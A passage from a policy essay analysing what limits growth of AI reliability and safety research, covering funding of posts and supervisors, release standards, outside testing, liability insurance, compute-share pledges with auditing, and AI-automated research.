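Comparing people who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one could also show how many move to capability work, if researchers recorded each person's team as well as their employer. If the fellows ended up on capability teams more often than those who missed out, the critics would be right about *c*. Interviews with hiring managers could help show whether those teams would otherwise have filled the same posts with equally good people.

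Measuring *f* would require experiments inside the labs. A developer could train copies of one model with and without a reliability method, keeping the computing power and other data the same, then compare the copies on capability benchmarks and give each to a randomly chosen group of customers. If customers used the reliable copy much more even though its benchmark scores were no higher, the method would be speeding up the field through sales rather than ability. For RLHF, the fair comparison would be with a copy trained on good example conversations, because Christiano and his critic disagreed about how well that alternative would have worked.

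It would be harder to show how much safety researchers sped up a method's arrival. Internal records with dates could show whether other teams were already developing the same idea, and how far they had got. If several teams were within months of developing RLHF when OpenAI published it, alignment researchers did little to speed up capability research, but their early start also gained little time for alignment.

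## Which measures would shift the balance?

Creating paid posts and finding supervisors for them would probably do more for reliability research than training more newcomers. Rules on testing and releasing AI models could create many of those posts, because companies would have to employ people to comply. But nobody appears to have measured how such rules affect careers in machine learning. The case for such rules rests on economic models, results from other fields and a few recent events at AI companies.

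### Three limits on the number of researchers

A newcomer to reliability research needs suitable training, a supervisor and a salary. The number of newcomers working in the field, W, is therefore the smallest of T, kS and P, where T is the number of trained people who want the work, S is the number of supervisors, k is the number of newcomers each supervisor can take, and P is the number of paid posts.

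Suppose a field has 250 trained people, 40 supervisors who can each take four newcomers, and 100 posts. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three ways of expanding the field.

| | Trained people | Newcomers that supervisors can take | Paid posts | Newcomers at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 250 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| Train 300 more people | 550 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| Fund 100 more posts | 250 | 160 | 200 | 160 |
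| Fund 100 more posts and add 20 supervisors | 250 | 240 | 200 | 200 |

Training 300 more people for the 100 posts in reliability research adds no researchers, because the number of posts stays the same. Funding 100 more posts adds only 60 researchers, because the field then runs out of supervisors.

Employers would still gain from more applicants. If ability follows a bell curve and employers could rank applicants perfectly, choosing 100 people from 550 instead of 250 would raise the average ability of those hired by about half a standard deviation. Real employers rank applicants much less accurately. Applications to MATS explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and with that accuracy the gain would be only 0.14 to 0.28 standard deviations.

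The model also leaves out people who create their own jobs by founding an organisation, and newcomers who later become supervisors. It treats researchers in the field as interchangeable, although a robustness researcher can't easily fill a vacancy in formal verification.

### Which limit matters most now?

Low acceptance rates suggest a shortage of posts, but they exaggerate it because people apply to several programmes. MATS made offers to about 5.5% of its summer 2026 applicants, and the Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applications. If 2,000 people each apply to five programmes that have 500 places between them, the programmes accept 5% of applications, yet a quarter of the people get a place. Many applicants may also fall below the required standard, so a programme can reject nearly everyone and still have empty places. Fellowship acceptance rates also don't measure the supply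 of lasting jobs, because fellowships are temporary.

The number of people whom selectors approved but could not fund or admit is more informative. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications but had money for 33, and MATS made offers to 120 people and put another 63 on its waiting list. At this level, money and places seem to be scarcer than able people.

The managers whom MATS Research interviewed at well-funded organisations had plenty of junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them. The main constraint at those organisations is therefore probably a shortage of supervisors, while for newcomers who depend on small grants it is a shortage of paid posts. In verification, it may still be a shortage of trained people.

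Employers could make it much clearer whether more training would help by publishing how many applicants met their standard for each post and how long the post stayed open. More training will do little if a junior post attracts ten acceptable candidates and fills within a month, but it may be what the field needs if the post stays open for half a year.

### Measures aimed at people and posts

The table compares six measures by what each would add. The evidence is mostly indirect.

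| Measure | What it adds | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fellowships | Trained people | High placement rates, but no published comparison with similar rejected applicants | Fellows compete for the same posts |
| Fellowships with a duty to serve | Trained people for a particular employer | 94% placement in CyberCorps, where leaving means repaying the scholarship | The employer stops hiring, or company pay makes repayment easy |
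| Permanent academic posts | Posts and supervisors | The median computing programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor | The first graduates take years, and professors can change topic |
| Training for supervisors | Supervisors | Interviews with employers | Experienced people have less time for their own research |
| Shared computing and model access | More useful posts outside companies | Researchers and computing power moved to industry over the same period | Companies restrict access, or recipients do capability research |
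| Changes to reviewing and prizes | Recognition | Non-mainstream papers did better after ACL matched reviewers to types of contribution | Reviewers may have little prejudice to remove |

Creating permanent academic posts is the only measure here that directly adds both jobs and supervisors. Assistant professors at one leading public university earned the equivalent of about $190,000 for a full year in 2022. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need $4.75 million to cover one such salary permanently, or $95 million to cover 20. Students' stipends and equipment would cost extra.

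A university might use the endowment to pay someone it would have hired anyway, in which case reliability research gains nothing. The donor can reduce this risk by requiring an additional post in a named subject. But tenure would still protect a professor who later moved into capability research.

Helping existing supervisors take more people may be quicker than adding new supervisors. Suppose a supervisor has 12 hours a week for newcomers and spends three on each, so can take four. If a research manager takes over one of those three hours by helping to plan projects and deal with obstacles, the supervisor can take six. For 40 supervisors, capacity rises from 160 to 240 newcomers, as much as adding 20 supervisors. The managers' work would total 240 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs. They would need to understand research but not to be leading researchers.

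These numbers are invented, and coordination would take up some of the time saved. MATS already employs research managers, so it could test the idea by randomly giving some mentors more of a manager's time and comparing their fellows' progress with that of other mentors' fellows.

Shared computing power would let more academics study large models, though not unreleased ones. The funder would have to restrict it to reliability projects, or capability researchers would use it too. Changing how conferences review papers would cost little, but the ICLR records show no large penalty for reliability topics, so better reviewing probably wouldn't draw many people into reliability research.

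### Standards for releasing a model

A release standard sets out what a company must show about a model before selling it, which gives reliability research a direct commercial value. Without a standard, a reliability team might only reduce complaints. If a company must meet one and expects a model to earn $100 million a week, a team that gets the model through the required tests four weeks sooner is worth $400 million in earlier sales.

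In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to investors that it has postponed some releases, or offered models to fewer people at first, to give safety measures time to keep up. Such delays give the company a reason to invest in safety work, but they don't show that it hired more reliability researchers, because it could have moved capability researchers onto the problem for a few weeks instead.

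A company can also weaken its own standard when a rival gets ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes legislation for frontier labs that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI systems building their successors, and the overall pace of development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), his plan would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggests letting the government block training or releases.

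Assessments and audits would create work for people who can find faults in models. The effect of the waiting period is less certain, because a lab could spend it on reliability research or have its capability researchers prepare the next training run. Anthropic recently delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Records of what its researchers worked on during those weeks would provide a small test of whether a delay moves people between the two fields.

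David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large labs can absorb fixed costs that would overwhelm businesses with many small custom models. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $40 million.

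Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but lawmakers could exempt small developers or make the requirements depend on a model's capabilities. An exemption would have a drawback, because users can download some small models and remove their safeguards. Expensive rules could create jobs at a few large labs while driving out smaller companies that might have hired reliability researchers to work on different problems.

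The American law that Amodei wants does not exist yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist. A company deciding how many testers to hire this year therefore can't count on a legal requirement.

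Researchers can create some pressure themselves. Amodei says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. In his experience, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. Job choices could plausibly change an industry this way, but the account comes from an employer with an interest in promoting it. The tactic should work better for senior researchers, whom companies compete to hire, than for juniors, who compete with one another for jobs.

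### Who pays for outside testing?

Outside testing could give reliability researchers access to unreleased models without making them employees of a lab. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the nonprofit testing organisation METR recently examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by interviewing staff and analysing about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

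Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Removing it helps avoid speeding up capability research, but it also makes the conclusions harder for others to check and leaves the testers with less to publish, which could matter to someone who hopes to return to a university.

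Anthropic is also experimenting with longer-term access for outsiders. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. He adds that a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI, which leading labs signed in September, advocates similar steps across the industry. The arrangement would affect careers more if regulators required it of every frontier lab, or if companies hired more of their own staff to prepare for the evaluators.

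Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and computing credits. Refusing payment helps keep METR independent. But if donors pay for all outside testing, that testing competes with other reliability research for their money.

A levy on large labs could bring in new money for testing without letting a lab choose its own testers. Employing 100 testers at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. Five labs could each pay $6 million a year into a fund, and a regulator could assign the testers. Each lab's share would equal the pay of 15 researchers at $400,000.

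Filling those 100 posts would not necessarily add 100 reliability researchers. If 60 of the testers left universities or nonprofits that could not replace them, the field would grow by only 40. A new testing requirement therefore needs to allow time to train testers, especially senior ones. Otherwise employers may mostly bid up the pay of people already in the field, as Goolsbee found when the American government spent more on research.

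### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for accidents, which gives it a reason to prevent them. The incentive is weak when an accident would cost more than the company owns, because the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $100 million.

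Suppose that a $200 million reliability programme would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million a year in expected damage but save the company only $50 million, so the company would not pay for it. If the law required the company to carry $50 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $500 million. The programme would cut that by $250 million, so the company would have a reason to fund it.

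This works only if the insurer can tell that the programme reduces the risk. If the premium is the same either way, the company has no reason to pay for the research, and may take less care because the insurer will cover its losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* uses "regulatory effect" to mean the extra care that insurers bring about, and weighs it against the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Insurers can inspect companies, refuse cover, make customers bear part of each loss or pay for safety research themselves. To do any of this well for AI, they would need to hire people who can judge how a model might fail.

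The same article reviews earlier cases in which insurance worked badly. Some insurers charged too little to win customers, and some encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information. The article argues that insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products.

Cristian Trout prefers a narrow requirement that AI companies insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. Each company would then help to pay for the others' accidents, which would give them a shared interest in research that no single company wants to fund. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but that company did not fund the article.

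Catastrophic AI accidents are very hard to price because insurers have no past losses to base premiums on. Insurance is therefore more likely to create testing jobs soon than to pay for basic alignment research.

### Reserving computing power for safety

A company could also promise a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly broke the pledge.

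OpenAI's pledge was weaker than it may have sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of the first year's amount is only 1.25% of the amount available four years later. A stronger pledge would commit a share of the computing power the company has at any given time, require it to publish the figures regularly and set a penalty for missing the target.

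Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate, which covers one week. Budgets also include salaries, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to a third would mean multiplying it by more than five.

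Gan asks whether a lab should take the extra computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. In his model, a lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the lab would take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts in general, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way.

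The monthly risk in the model is [h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S), where h is the danger of running models at their current capability, k is the danger of each further gain, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk in every later month. If safety's share of computing power is s, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to ½ + ½√(s/5%). Tripling the share from 5% to 15% raises that rate by only about 37%.

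Gan then lets customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service during the 18 months. If customers provide all the extra computing power, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of that computing power early lowers the chance to 51%, because early discoveries protect against more of the later risk. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the best plan that takes computing power only from customers lowers it to 14%.

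Taking computing power from capability research has an extra benefit, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become free when capability research ends. The better source of extra computing power depends on how many of those chips could then serve customers. If all of them could do so immediately, the extra computing power should come from what customers use now. If none could, some should come from capability research too.

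The answer also depends on how much of the lab's computing power capability research already uses. Gan finds that when the share is above 64%, capability research should contribute in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that capability research should contribute, although the 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's own share may be below 64%.

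All of these results are scenarios. The 75%, the 18 months and the expected benefit of a pause come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose many of the other values himself. The main version assumes that danger ends when the lab reaches its goal. Only one lab follows the rules, and the model represents its rivals as a 12-month limit on delay. Changing how quickly extra service loses value to customers can reverse the answer about who should pay.

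The model also leaves out researchers. It assumes that a lab can nearly triple the computing power it puts into safety and get something useful from it, subject only to diminishing returns. If the safety team has too few people who know which experiments to run, some of that computing power might achieve very little. A computing pledge would therefore work better alongside more supervisors and posts.

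### Can outsiders check a computing pledge?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. A company would log every computing job, separate capability work from everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had not counted as capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used.

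If a company had mislabelled 10% of the computing power in that group, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the mistake, and many projects serve both aims.

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes cheating harder, but it would probably count research on learning from human feedback as capability work. A lab that wanted to report a high safety share would have a reason to choose topics that overlap little with capability, such as testing for dangerous failures.

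They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, an audit could easily detect capability research falling from 66% to 20%, as in one of their examples, but could not reliably detect safety research rising from 5% to 8%.

The choice of topic also matters in Gan's model. Without knowing how safety research works, a regulator could choose a rule that leaves the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove that extra risk in the cases Gan tested, but learning only whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

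### Does headcount still matter when AI does research?

Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. AI also does some of the research at frontier labs. Anthropic estimates that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research computing power in one week of July, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a benchmark of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

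On the optimistic view, automation would relieve the shortage of people. A supervisor who can't take on another newcomer could give experiments to AI agents instead, and a small reliability team could do the work of a large one. Organisations would also depend less on the number of people trained through fellowships each year.

The opposing view is that automation mainly helps with work that is easy to check. Suppose a team has 100 research tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. Agents attempt all of them and get half right. If a person needs half an hour to check each result, checking takes 50 hours and redoing the 50 failures takes 150. The total is 200 hours, a saving of a third. But if each check takes two hours, the total is 350 hours, which is 50 more than the team would have needed without the agents.

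An agent that succeeds with probability p on a task that would take a researcher t hours saves time only if checking its work takes less than p × t hours. A capability researcher can often check a new training method by running a benchmark. A reliability researcher who asks an agent whether a model would deceive its users may need much longer to decide whether the answer is right.

AI tools could widen the imbalance even if they speed up both fields. For example, if AI did some tasks ten times as fast and didn't help with the rest, a capability project with 90% of its work in those tasks would go about 5.3 times as fast. A reliability project with 60% of its work in them would go only about 2.2 times as fast. The capability project's speedup would then be about 2.4 times as large.

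The division doesn't always favour capability, though. Software can check a formal proof, so verification may gain more from AI than many capability projects. Automated attacks on models are also easy to score. It takes longer to decide what to prove, whether a test resembles real use and what a surprising result means. If the second view is right, fellowships should spend more time on those judgements and less on routine coding.

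Automation also makes research depend more on money for computing. A researcher who used $2,000 of AI a day at list prices would spend $500,000 over 250 working days. That equals the maximum salary in Anthropic's March advertisement for alignment research and is more than twice the assistant professor's pay in the endowment example. A lab presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but a university or nonprofit may have to pay the full price. If a donor funds a reliability post without a computing budget, the researcher could fall far behind researchers at a lab.

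Headcount will become a poorer measure of how much reliability research gets done. A team of ten with plenty of computing power may produce more than a team of thirty without it. But the number of people who can judge the results will still matter, and today most of them learn that skill in the junior jobs that AI is taking over.
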